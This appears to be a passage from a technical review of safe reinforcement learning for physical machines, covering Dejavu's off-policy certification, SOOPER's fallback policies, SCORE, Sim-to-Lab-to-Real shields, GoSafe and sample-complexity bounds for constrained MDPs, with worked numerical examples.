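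This works only if the baseline sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. Recordings of a car that never swerves contain no information about what would happen if it did. The baseline therefore has to choose its actions partly at random.

In a run of many steps, the weights multiply:

weighted cost of a run = sum over t of γ^t × (product of the weights up to step t) × cost at step t.

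A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of almost 14,000, so a single run could dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the product (at about 2.7 in the experiments). Training in the simulator also penalises the candidate for moving far from the baseline, which keeps most products close to 1.

The cap lowers the estimate whenever it applies, so it can make an unsafe candidate look safe. The safety proof assumes that the cap never applies. Engineers can check this assumption by averaging the capped products, a figure that Tangri and Calliess call the *retained mass*. The retained mass is 1 if the cap never applies and lower otherwise.

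Capping the weight of each step separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimate would average no more than the baseline's cost, so it would leave out all the extra cost of a more dangerous candidate.

### Betting on the candidate

A weighted average from a limited number of runs is still uncertain. Dejavu handles this with a *betting confidence sequence*, a statistical bound that works like a gambler's record. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each recorded run that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Suppose that all weighted costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with m for the rescaled limit and Y for the cost of one run. Each run multiplies the gambler's capital by

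1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run's cost is known.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, these bets at best break even on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. Reaching 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe.

With α = 0.0375, the capital has to reach 26.7. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, if every run has a cost of 0.2, the capital grows by 30% per run and passes 26.7 after 13 runs. If every run has a cost of 0.4, it grows by 10% per run and needs 35 runs. If every run has a cost of 0.6, it shrinks by 10% per run.

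The same calculation gives an upper bound U on the candidate's cost, which is the highest average cost that the bets have not yet ruled out. After n runs, Dejavu promotes the candidate to be the new baseline if

U_n + an allowance for costs after the recording ends ≤ d.

The allowance assumes the highest possible cost at every step after a recording ends. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, it is 37 for a recording of 100 steps but only 0.004 for one of 1,000 steps. The recordings therefore have to be long unless the task itself ends.

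Engineers can apply the rule after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes, because Ville's inequality holds for any stopping time. With an ordinary confidence bound, every extra check would give an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck.

An unsafe candidate has at most an α chance of gaining a certificate, however much data engineers collect, because the bets on it do not gain on average and only a lucky streak could let it through. Dejavu can refuse a candidate early if the capital is growing too slowly. Early refusal may reject a safe policy by mistake, but it cannot cause an unsafe one to be approved.

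### An error budget for endless updates

Engineers who keep improving a system may run hundreds of tests. If each had a 0.0375 chance of approving an unsafe policy, these chances would add up to more than 1 after 27 tests, and the guarantee would be empty. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total for the system's whole lifetime and divide it into shrinking shares:

share i = total / ((i + 1)(i + 2)), for i = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

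With a total of 0.075, the first three shares are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. Even infinitely many shares add up to only 0.075.

Each share must cover every test against the same baseline. Dejavu gives half of the first share, 0.01875, to the first candidate. If that candidate fails, the second gets 0.009375 and the third 0.003125. Their tests can reuse the recordings from the failed test.

When a candidate passes, it becomes the baseline, and engineers start a new set of recordings. The error allowance from its test carries over to the next test. For example, if the first candidate passes, the next test gets 0.01875 plus two thirds of the second share, or about 0.027. The carryover is valid because approving a safe policy uses up none of the permitted chance of error. If the policy was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and the proof has to count that failure only once. If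 every candidate passes, the allowance per test settles near 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero.

The resulting theorem shows that the chance of at least one deployed policy exceeding the cost limit is at most the total budget plus the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. In the experiments these were 7.5% and 2.5%, so the bound was 10%.

The theorem also requires that nobody trains or selects a candidate using recordings or test results from the current baseline. Otherwise, training might favour a candidate that happens to look good in those recordings. The theorem allows data from earlier baselines, so engineers could use it to correct the simulator between updates, though Tangri and Calliess did not try this.

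### What a better simulator changes

Dejavu's test uses only real costs and the action probabilities of the two policies, so an inaccurate simulator cannot make it invalid. But training in an inaccurate simulator can produce candidate policies that are unsafe or only just safe, and testing those takes a lot of data.

Tangri and Calliess show how this depends on the candidate's slack on the real system. Leaving out the small allowance for late costs,

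slack ≥ (d − d_sim) − ε, where ε = c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)).

d_sim is the cost limit used in simulation, and c_max is the highest possible cost of a step. ε₀ measures how much the simulated and real starting states differ, and ε_T measures how much the dynamics differ on average along the candidate's simulated runs. Both ε₀ and ε_T lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the real limit is 2, the simulated limit is 0.5, costs are at most 1 per step and the starting states are identical. If ε_T is 0.01, then ε is 0.9 and the candidate has at least 0.6 of slack. If ε_T is 0.02, then ε is 1.8 and the formula no longer guarantees any slack. The candidate may still be safe, but engineers cannot count on it passing.

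Halving the slack roughly doubles the number of runs needed if the main difficulty is the wide range of possible weighted costs, and can quadruple it if the main difficulty is noise. The range alone can require many runs. In the first benchmark below, the formula implies that even a candidate with zero cost would need about 425 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test.

Engineers could also use the simulator within the test without invalidating it. A cost model trained in simulation can cancel some of the noise in the real data, and errors in that model would not bias the result. Tangri and Calliess decided against this method because it triples the range of possible values, and a wider range requires more runs.

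### How Dejavu compared with other methods

The three benchmarks used a second simulator in place of the real system. In each, Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

| Benchmark | Task | Cost | Limit | Main error in the training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Run forward quickly | 1 per step above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Real motors respond 10–30% more strongly |
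| PointGoal | Reach a goal among hazards | 1 per step in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, and commands arrive one step late |
| IcyLake | Cross a 4 × 4 grid | 1 per visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |

Each method ran with 20 random seeds, starting from the same safe policies. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learns directly on the real system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods.

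One of those was high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015. HCPI also tests candidates on weighted recordings of a policy in use, but it fixes the amount of data in advance, and each test has its own chance of error. At the 0.075 per test used here, those chances add up to more than 1 after 14 tests. HCPI used a fifth of its recordings to train a candidate and the rest to test it. It stayed safe but barely improved on the starting policy. Dejavu differs from HCPI both in its test and in getting candidates from a simulator, so the comparison does not show how much the simulator contributed.

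SPiDR, the other safe method, trained without real data, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying several values on the "real" system, including no penalty at all on two benchmarks. An engineer with a dangerous machine could not safely do that. On IcyLake, the planned starting weight of 120 was so pessimistic that no policy could meet the limit even in simulation, so they tried lower weights and settled on 5.

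The evidence for Dejavu's safety also has weaknesses. The retained mass averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks, so the cap did apply and the theorem's assumption did not fully hold. If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step of HalfCheetahVelocity, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. An error that large would require the worst possible costs wherever the cap applies, so the actual error was probably much smaller. Still, the evidence for safety on that benchmark is the measured costs, not the proof. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a failure rate below 10%, because even if none had failed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

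### Choosing among ready-made policies

Dejavu can only certify candidates that act much like the policy already in use. SafeAPT, an earlier method published by Rituraj Kaushik, Karol Arndt and Ville Kyrki in 2022, lets the robot try policies that may differ more. It first trains a varied collection of policies in simulation. According to Tangri and Calliess, it then uses data from the real robot to choose among them with safe Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt.

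Suppose the collection contains 500 gaits. In a search of this kind, the robot tests one gait at a time and, as in SafeOpt, tries only those it can already certify as safe. The gaits can be neural networks, because the robot only chooses from a list and does not adjust their many parameters.

But searching a collection of gaits fails if none of them is safe on the real robot. Every trial then breaks the limit, so the best possible outcome is that the predictions rule out every gait before the robot moves. Engineers then have to train a new collection, perhaps in a better simulator or with a stricter limit. A varied collection is more likely to include a safe gait because its members do not all depend on the same simulated physics.

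### Exploring with a fallback policy

A new policy does not have to be safe by itself if a safe one can take over in time. Wendl and colleagues use this idea in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The method starts with a cautious *fallback policy*, trained in a simulator or from existing recordings. A less cautious policy controls the system until its next action might lead to a breach of the cost limit, and then the fallback takes over.

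Before each action, a program calculates

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the fallback policy from then on. It includes a penalty for model uncertainty. If the total is below d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the run.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the limit is 2, and a car has incurred a cost of 0.8 after ten steps. The discount γ^10 is about 0.35. If the ambitious policy proposes accelerating and Q is 4, the total is 0.8 + 0.35 × 4 = 2.2, so the fallback policy takes over. If it proposes coasting and Q is 3, the total is 1.85 and the car is allowed to coast. After more runs through the same bend, the model's uncertainty may fall enough to lower Q for accelerating to 3.3. The total is then 1.96, so the car is allowed to accelerate there in a later run.

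SOOPER allows more freedom than ActSafe, which runs a policy only after certifying it for a whole run. SOOPER can run a policy that would break the limit if it ran uninterrupted, and the car can enter states that the fallback policy would avoid.

### Why the switch keeps the limit

The safety proof relies on the program allowing an action only if the fallback policy could then finish the run within the limit. If an action fails this check, the fallback policy takes over from a state that the previous check covered. If no action fails, the accumulated cost never reaches the limit. The switch to the fallback policy has to be permanent, because Q describes the cost only if that policy stays in control.

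Wendl and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every run. They assume that the fallback policy is feasible in the worst case, that the real dynamics lie in the set of dynamics considered, and that the model's error bounds hold as it learns. Each real run can shrink the set of dynamics considered.

For the proof, the penalty on model uncertainty needs a weight of

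C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β/σ.

C depends on the highest cost per step and on the model, n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the confidence intervals, and σ is the standard deviation of the system's noise. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940, so a model uncertainty of 0.001 adds almost 6 to the cost of a step. Unless the model is extremely accurate, the fallback policy would take over almost immediately.

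Wendl and colleagues compared several penalty weights in a cart-and-pole task. Larger weights kept the cost within the limit more consistently but earned less reward.

### Learning to avoid the switch

A fallback policy that keeps taking over can block learning, as a safety filter does when it stops a car at every narrow gap. SOOPER addresses this through how it trains the ambitious policy.

The policy trains in a model learned from the real data. A simulated run ends where a real run would switch to the fallback policy, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there. Suppose the policy can earn 3 before a switch and the fallback policy would earn another 10, for a total of 13. Training then steers the policy towards a route that earns 20 without a switch, but towards the switch if the best such route earns only 11.

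Because the switch already enforces the cost limit, this training doesn't need its own, and engineers can use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which are simpler than those for a CMDP. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Real data from those states reduces the uncertainty, which lowers Q and lets later runs go further before a switch. SOOPER explores while learning the task, without the separate exploration stage that ActSafe needs.

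The second theorem of Wendl and colleagues concerns *regret*, the difference between the reward of the best safe policy and the reward actually earned, added up over all runs. For N runs,

total regret ≤ a constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ is the most that the runs could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many runs would double the total regret and halve the average per run. In reality Γ grows with N, so the bound guarantees a falling average only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This is possible when the dynamics are smooth. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy, so it allows poor performance throughout exploration.

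This result also requires the fallback policy's cost from every state to be no higher than the best safe policy's. Otherwise the switch might interrupt the best policy even when the model is perfect. This condition is demanding because the fallback policy has to recover well from states it would never enter on its own.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five seeds each. They changed the dynamics between training the fallback policy and starting online learning. SPiDR supplied the fallback policies, so these experiments began with a safe policy already produced in simulation.

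The SOOPER experiments measured the highest average cost at any point during learning, which is stricter than measuring only the final policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and on each it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the limit. The other methods included SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard algorithms for CMDPs.

Further tests changed one part of the method at a time:

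- Without the early end to simulated runs, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the fallback. On the cart-and-pole and race-car tasks it kept incurring high costs and did not reach the best safe performance.
- With a standard CMDP algorithm in place of this training but the same switching rule, learning remained safe but was slower and ended with less reward. The switching rule therefore seems to provide the safety, and the training method much of the improvement.
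- With a hand-written fallback that simply braked, a robot looking for a small goal stayed safe but learned more slowly than with a fallback trained on a larger goal. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 runs.

SOOPER also stayed within the limit when Wendl and colleagues added random noise to the actions, up to an eighth of their full range in either direction, although the safety proof assumes a simpler kind of noise. In another test, the cart-and-pole policy saw only small greyscale images but still stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible performance.

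The strongest evidence comes from testing SOOPER on a real race car, in much the same task as in the SPiDR experiments. The policy issued 60 commands a second, with delays in both the motors and the position measurements. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning.

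A second experiment on the car used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit. The simulator-trained policy from the first experiment generated those recordings, so this version still depended on simulation producing a policy fit to drive the real car.

### Limiting training to actions learned from real data

Real data can also influence the decision earlier, by limiting the actions a policy can learn in simulation. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) presents SCORE, a method that starts with a policy that has learned a task from demonstrations on a real robot. SCORE improves this policy in simulation while keeping it within the original policy's *support*, the set of actions that the original policy could already produce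 in a given situation.

In one example, a robot arm has to reach a light bulb behind a barrier that is missing from the simulator. Ordinary training in the simulator finds the straight path, which fails in reality. The demonstrations all go around the barrier, so a policy restricted to their actions does too, even though nothing in the simulator requires it.

The original policy turns an observation and a random number into an action. SCORE leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second one to choose the number. If the original takes a fast route in 10% of runs and a slow one in 90%, the second policy can learn to choose the fast route every time. A penalty for differing from the original would discourage such a large change. The main version of SCORE also adds a small correction to each action, so it can take actions slightly outside the set the original policy could produce.

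On eight tasks with a real robot hand, SCORE raised the average success rate from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The improved policy also finished tasks in 36.8% fewer steps than the original. SCORE improved the policy entirely in simulation, without new real data.

The gains depended on the variety of the demonstrations. For one task, Yu and colleagues trained two original policies on equally large sets of demonstrations, one with only good grasps and the other also including misses and drops followed by recoveries. The two policies performed about equally well, but SCORE reached 40% success with the first and 100% with the second. SCORE could not teach a robot to pinch a carrot if the original policy had never learned to pinch.

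SCORE aims to improve performance, though it may also improve safety. Its objective contains only reward, and Yu and colleagues set no cost limit and did not count harmful events. They do describe dangerous behaviour in the alternative methods. After unrestricted training, one policy struck the table hard with the robot's hand to trap a ball, a trick that worked only in the simulator. By keeping to familiar actions, SCORE probably prevents some accidents of this kind.

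Restricting a new policy to actions in the original policy's support cannot guarantee a cost limit, because the support may include rare harmful actions. Suppose a car's original policy brakes late in 1 out of 20 approaches, and late braking has a cost of 10 while normal braking has a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.5, which is below a limit of 2. If late braking saves time and the simulator underestimates the danger, the trained policy may brake late every time, which raises the average cost to 10.

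Engineers could put such a policy through a test like Dejavu's before using it, but the cap on the weights could let an unsafe policy pass. Late braking would have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, which the cap would reduce to about 2.7. The estimated cost would then be 0.05 × 2.7 × 10, or about 1.4. Engineers could detect the problem by checking the retained mass, which would be about 0.14 instead of 1.

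## Where the first safe policy comes from

Dejavu, SOOPER and ActSafe can all improve on a safe policy, but none of them creates the first one. Each starts from a policy that somebody already has reason to trust:

| Method | Requirement for the first policy | Suggested sources |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Its real cost is within the limit | A simulator or recorded demonstrations |
| SOOPER | Its cost is within the limit under every model that the simulator's stated error allows | A simulator, recorded data or demonstrations |
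| Dejavu | Its real cost is within the limit | A controller already in use or a previously validated policy |

In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues call the assumption of a safe first policy crucial, because ensuring safety is unrealistic without any prior knowledge of the system. Tangri and Calliess accept a first policy that is safe by construction or that has passed a statistical test using its runs on the real system. They criticise the common practice of running trials of a policy whose safety is in doubt, but their own approach also needs such trials if the first policy is not safe by construction.

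The requirement for a safe starting policy is circular when engineers turn to the real system because the simulator has yielded no safe policy. Suppose they have trained in the simulator for the lowest possible penalised cost and reached 2.3, with a limit of 2. They then have no policy from the simulator that they can show to be safe, so it cannot supply the starting point for any of the three methods.

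But a policy that fails certification in the simulator may still be safe. Its real cost could be 0.8 even if its penalised cost is 2.3. If engineers have other evidence that the real cost is low, they can run the policy, and the data will reduce the uncertainty about the states it visits. Once the assumed gap has shrunk enough, the policy will pass certification, and ActSafe can use the policy's slack to certify others.

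SOOPER's proof requires the policy to be safe under every model still considered possible, so a good safety record alone is not enough. Wendl and colleagues allow engineers to learn that set of models from recordings instead of taking it from a simulator. The record therefore helps if engineers use its data to rule out the models under which the policy would be unsafe.

### Safe data for a better simulator

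Improving the simulator meets the same difficulty, because the most informative runs are often the ones that nobody can show to be safe. In the earlier friction example, the engineer knew only that the coefficient was between 0.4 and 0.8. A car can take a bend of radius r at speed v without skidding only if

friction coefficient ≥ v²/(9.8 × r).

A policy that always drives slowly can produce hours of recordings without narrowing the range of possible friction coefficients. Taking a bend of 1-metre radius at 1 metre per second shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.10, which the engineer already knew. A run without a skid at 2.2 metres per second would raise the lower end of the range to 0.49, but the car will skid at that speed if the true coefficient is 0.4.

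Engineers can avoid this problem when a measurement needs no policy. For example, they can lock the car's wheels and drag it across the floor with a spring scale. A 3 kg car weighs about 29 newtons, so if it takes 16 newtons to keep it sliding, the coefficient of friction is about 0.55. Weighing parts and testing a motor on a bench are similarly safe. This is an advantage of improving the simulator, since online learning cannot begin without running a policy. However, bench tests can miss effects that appear only when the car is driven, such as a load that shifts in a fast turn.

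When a measurement requires movement, engineers can choose the most informative run among those already certified as safe. ActSafe's exploration stage does this, and Schillinger and colleagues applied safe active learning to a high-pressure fuel supply system in 2018. Engineers can make less cautious measurements as the certified region grows, but they need other grounds for considering the first one safe.

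### Evidence from outside the simulator

**Hand-designed controllers.** An engineer may be able to check that a simple controller is safe without trusting the whole simulator. For example, braking to a halt keeps a car safe on level ground if it has enough room to stop. SOOPER's fallback was a hand-written braking controller of this kind.

Control theory can also provide a mathematical proof that a controller is safe, usually for a limited range of conditions. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) compares such controllers with neural policies that passed a statistical check. In simulation, the neural policies' safe operating region was 6 times as large as the controllers' on a cart-and-pole task and 224 times as large on a quadrotor. On the real machines, the researchers ran only policies that had a proof or had passed the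 check. Policies from the last stage of training transferred better than those from the first stage, which had smaller safe regions. A hand-designed controller may therefore be a sound starting point but still fail after a modest disturbance. A safety proof also relies on a model of the machine, so errors in that model can make the proof wrong for the real machine.

**Recorded operation.** If a person or an older controller has run the machine for years, its log provides evidence without new risk. Engineers can apply the betting test that Tangri and Calliess use for a first policy. In their experiments they allowed a 2.5% chance of error at this stage, so the gambler's capital had to reach 40. In the earlier example, with a rescaled limit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2 in every run, that takes 15 runs. The test is valid only if the log includes the bad runs, because any driver would look safe if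 the crashes were deleted.

A log of a human operator's actions also has limited uses afterwards, because Dejavu's weights depend on the baseline's action probabilities and nobody knows the exact probability that a person would have braked at a given moment. Engineers would have to estimate those probabilities, which adds an error that Dejavu's proof does not cover.

Recorded safe runs can also supply a fallback. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that learns from occasional human judgments which situations are probably unsafe. When the warning system triggers, a backup controller steers the robot towards a recorded safe run that avoids these situations, then follows it. This reduced errors, whereas forbidding the original controller to enter the region flagged as probably unsafe moved the errors to the corners of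 obstacles instead.

**Demonstrations.** People can also show a robot how to do a task safely, and a policy can learn to imitate them. The demonstrations used for SCORE led around a barrier missing from the simulator, so they contained safety information that simulated training could not have supplied. But if the policy drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, it may reach states where no one showed it what to do. Evidence that the demonstrator is safe is therefore weaker evidence that the policy is safe, so the policy needs careful trials of its own.

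**Supervised trials at low speed or energy.** Engineers can limit the harm of a first run by running the machine slowly, even if they cannot predict where it will go. On the race car, the cost of each step inside an obstacle's radius is the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. At a quarter of the speed, the cost per step falls to a sixteenth, but the car takes four times as many steps to cover the same distance. The total cost of a crossing therefore falls to about a quarter, for example from 8 to about 2. Driving slowly does not reduce the separate cost of leaving the arena, so the engineers would also need a barrier or a person ready to stop the car.

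A human supervisor acts as a fallback policy, and low speed gives that person time to react. In half a second, a car travels 2 metres at 4 metres per second, but 25 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) mentions TRANSIC, a system in which people correct a robot arm as it works to repair errors that the simulator did not model. Supervision is less useful for machines that fail faster than a person can react or that have no safe way to stop. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed trial in the physical world cannot simply be rerun or rolled back.

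Slow trials also provide little evidence about safety at higher speeds. A hundred safe runs at 0.5 metres per second are enough to trust a car's slow policy and begin cautious expansion from it, but they don't justify allowing full speed.

### A rig between the simulator and the real system

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that trains a policy in two stages before it runs in the real world. The policy trains first in simulation, where collisions do no harm, and then in a "Lab", a controlled setting closer to the places where the robot will work. The Lab stage is based on existing industry practice: car makers use test tracks, and Boston Dynamics tests its four-legged robots in special warehouses. The robot in the study had to find its way through rooms using only a colour camera.

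Hsu and colleagues train two policies together. The *performance policy* pursues the task, and the *backup policy* only tries to avoid failure. The backup policy learns from a safety margin g(s), which for a mobile robot can be based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. A value of −0.5 means that the robot is 50 cm clear, and a value of 0 or more means that it has failed. The program estimates

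Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × max(g(s), lowest Q available in the next state).

The discount γ starts at 0.8 and rises towards 1 during training. When γ is near 1, Q is the worst margin the robot will reach if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The cost in a CMDP instead adds up harm over a run. Using the margin also lets the backup policy learn from near misses, because a robot that passes 5 cm from a table gets a different signal from one that passes at 50 cm, even though neither touches it.

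A *shield* selects which policy acts. If Q for the performance policy's action is above a chosen threshold, the backup policy acts instead. With a threshold of −0.1, the shield blocks any action predicted to bring the robot within 10 cm of an obstacle. The performance policy can regain control at the next step.

In simulation, the backup policy chooses all the actions at first and the shield is off. Training gradually hands control to the performance policy and turns the shield on. Both policies can also receive a random number that selects a style of movement, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Lab training adjusts how often each style occurs, which allows a statistical guarantee for new rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

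expected performance ≥ average Lab performance − √((K + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

Here N is the number of Lab environments, and K measures how far Lab training has moved the mix of styles from the one learned in simulation. Performance lies between 0 and 1 and counts as 0 if the robot ever fails. If average Lab performance is 0.9, K is 5 and δ is 0.01, the guarantee is only 0.65 with 100 environments and 0.82 with 1,000. A company with one test track could not use the formula this way, because each environment has to be a separate sample of the places where the robot will work.

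Hsu and colleagues' method reduced safety violations by 4% to 77% compared with earlier safe learning methods, depending on the setting. Its guaranteed performance in new environments was between 70% and 90%. They also ran a real four-legged robot three times in each of ten indoor spaces, and report that the results supported the guarantee.

The study is weaker evidence for physical rigs than its name suggests, because its Lab was also a simulation, though a more realistic one in some experiments. The guarantee covers new rooms of the same kind as those in the Lab, so it does not extend to differences between simulated and real floors. Violations during Lab training fell but did not disappear. The backup policy was trained in the first simulator, so its safety was uncertain in the same way as that of any other policy trained there. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that after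 transfer to real hardware, a robot may keep succeeding at its task while its safety interventions come too late.

A physical rig can still provide the data needed to find a safe policy if it makes failures less harmful. With foam obstacles, a tether and no people nearby, engineers might accept a cost limit of 10 where the real site requires 2. A policy with a penalised cost of 2.3 could then run on the rig, and the data collected there might reduce the penalty enough for the policy to meet the real site's limit. This works only for the parts of the machine's behaviour that are the same on the rig and at the site. For example, a tether that prevents a robot from falling may also change how it walks.

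### When safe policies form separate regions

Even from a trustworthy first policy, safe learning may not reach a useful one. Suppose a robot walks safely at low speeds and trots safely at high ones, but stumbles at every speed in between. SafeOpt cannot get from the slow walk to the trot, because every series of small changes passes through gaits that break the safety limit. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) note in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur even in simple linear control systems.

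GoSafe crosses such gaps by interrupting risky experiments. SafeOpt treats a run as something that nobody can stop once it has begun, but on a robot a program can watch the state and hand control to a backup policy. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It keeps the starting state fixed and expands the set of safe policies step by step, as SafeOpt does.
2. It also varies the starting state, to learn from which states each known policy can recover.
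3. It tries policies from anywhere in the search space, including ones that may be unsafe. If the state reaches the border of the region from which a known policy can recover, that policy takes over.

In the first two stages, GoSafe certifies a new combination of policy a′ and starting state x′ from a tested combination (a, x) if

safety margin at (a, x) − L_a × |a′ − a| − L_x × (|x′ − x| + μ) ≥ 0.

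The margin is the lower end of the confidence interval for the safety value. L_a and L_x limit how fast that value can change with the policy and the state, and μ is the spacing of the grid of states. Suppose the margin is 0.6, L_a = 1, L_x = 2 and μ = 0.05. If the policy changes by 0.2 and the state by 0.1, the remaining margin is 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.1. This is above zero, so the new combination of policy and state is safe.

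If a run in the third stage finishes without interruption, the new policy joins the safe set and the first stage can expand around it. An interrupted policy may still be safe, since the program stops runs early. GoSafe can therefore try it again once the recoverable region has grown past the point where the run was interrupted.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a real Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven rotating arm that has to balance a pole. The search covered two numbers in the controller. The third stage began after 20 experiments in the first stage and 100 in the second. The program had to interrupt most of its runs, but it eventually found a separate safe region containing a slightly better controller. The pole never fell in several repetitions of the whole search. A competing method without this protection found a similar controller within 28 experiments in one search and 18 in another,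 but it failed 10 times in the first search and 7 times in the second.

The result depends on conditions that many machines do not meet. The program has to monitor the full state throughout the run, and it needs known limits on how fast safety can change. It also has to start experiments from chosen states, which is easy with a pendulum but hard with a drone. The proof assumes that a policy and a starting state fully determine the run, so it does not cover an unexpected gust. GoSafe can find the best policy only if a backup can recover from every state in that policy's run. The program will always interrupt a drone's best manoeuvre if it passes through a position from which no known policy recovers.

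GoSafe also needs a first safe policy, which Baumann and colleagues say often comes from simulation or knowledge of the machine. GoSafe is less likely to get stuck in a poor starting region, but it does not remove the circularity. A later version, GoSafeOpt, is meant to scale the search to larger systems, but As and colleagues still count GoSafe and its successors among the methods that suit only policies with a few parameters.

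A learned model of the dynamics offers another way to get from slow walking to the trot. The practical version of ActSafe does not require a new policy to resemble an earlier one, so it could certify the trot directly if the model were accurate enough in the states that trotting involves, but data from slow walking may not make it that accurate. A simulator could at least provide evidence that a second region exists. Engineers could then look for a separate first policy there, for example by testing the trot on a treadmill with a harness.

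### Facts to establish before the first real run

Whether a project can start depends on the particular machine. Before its first run, engineers need to find out:

1. **How the most cautious policy fails the simulator's test.** If it exceeds the limit even without the penalty, the simulator predicts real harm, and other evidence has to be strong enough to overturn that prediction. If only the penalty pushes it over, the evidence has to show that the simulator is more accurate than assumed.
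2. **Whether the machine can stop safely, and from which states.** A parked car can, but a drone in flight cannot simply switch off. If no safe stop exists, engineers need a tested backup policy before they try anything new.
3. **What evidence supports the first policy apart from the simulator.** They should know how many runs it covers, whether the log includes failures, and whether the load, surface and hardware were the same.
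4. **How much harm one failed run could do at the planned speed and energy.** If the worst outcome is a scratched bumper, supervised trials may be acceptable without a certificate. If it is an injury, they are not.
5. **Whether a person or program can intervene in time.** This depends on the delay in the sensors, the decision and the motors, and on how far the machine moves in the meantime.
6. **Whether safe measurements can reveal what is uncertain.** If a bench test can settle the friction, improving the simulator comes first. If the uncertain effect appears only in motion, the engineers need a safe policy that produces at least a little of it.
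7. **Whether the policy they want is reachable from the one they have.** If every intermediate policy is unsafe, they need a backup that can interrupt the run, a model that is accurate on the far side, or another safe starting point.

If the machine has no safe stop, no reliable record and no tolerable way to fail, engineers should not run it yet. Bench tests can still improve the simulator, and a rig or a change to the machine may make a first run acceptable.

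## How much real data and performance each remedy costs

Once a machine has a safe first policy, engineers still have to decide how many real runs to use to make that policy useful. The clearest theoretical results are for tasks with a finite number of states and actions. In these tasks, learning takes far more data when even the safest policy barely meets the safety limit than when it meets the limit easily.

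### Allowing a small violation or none

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many samples of the dynamics an algorithm needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. They considered two requirements. *Relaxed feasibility* lets the policy's cost exceed the limit by up to ε, while *strict feasibility* allows no excess at all. For S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

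relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The *Slater constant* ζ is the cost limit minus the lowest expected cost of any policy, so it is the most slack that any policy has. Take a small task with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, a limit of 2 and ε = 0.5:

| Highest cost allowed | Lowest cost of any policy | Slater constant ζ | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Any value up to 2 | Not in the formula | 1.6 million |
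| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71 million |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 284 million |

The formulas omit constants, so only the ratios between their results are meaningful. Because ζ is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of samples. If the safest policy has a cost of exactly 2, then ζ is 0 and the strict bound is infinite.

The extra factor has a simple explanation. To be sure of meeting the limit despite estimation errors, the algorithm has to train with a stricter limit, lower by some margin Δ. One way to meet the stricter limit is to mix the best policy with the safest one, using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs. A run can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), so the mixture loses at most

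Δ/ζ × 1/(1 − γ)

in reward. To keep this loss below ε, the margin can be no larger than εζ(1 − γ), which is 0.075 in the second row of the table and 0.0375 in the third. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so half the error takes four times as many.

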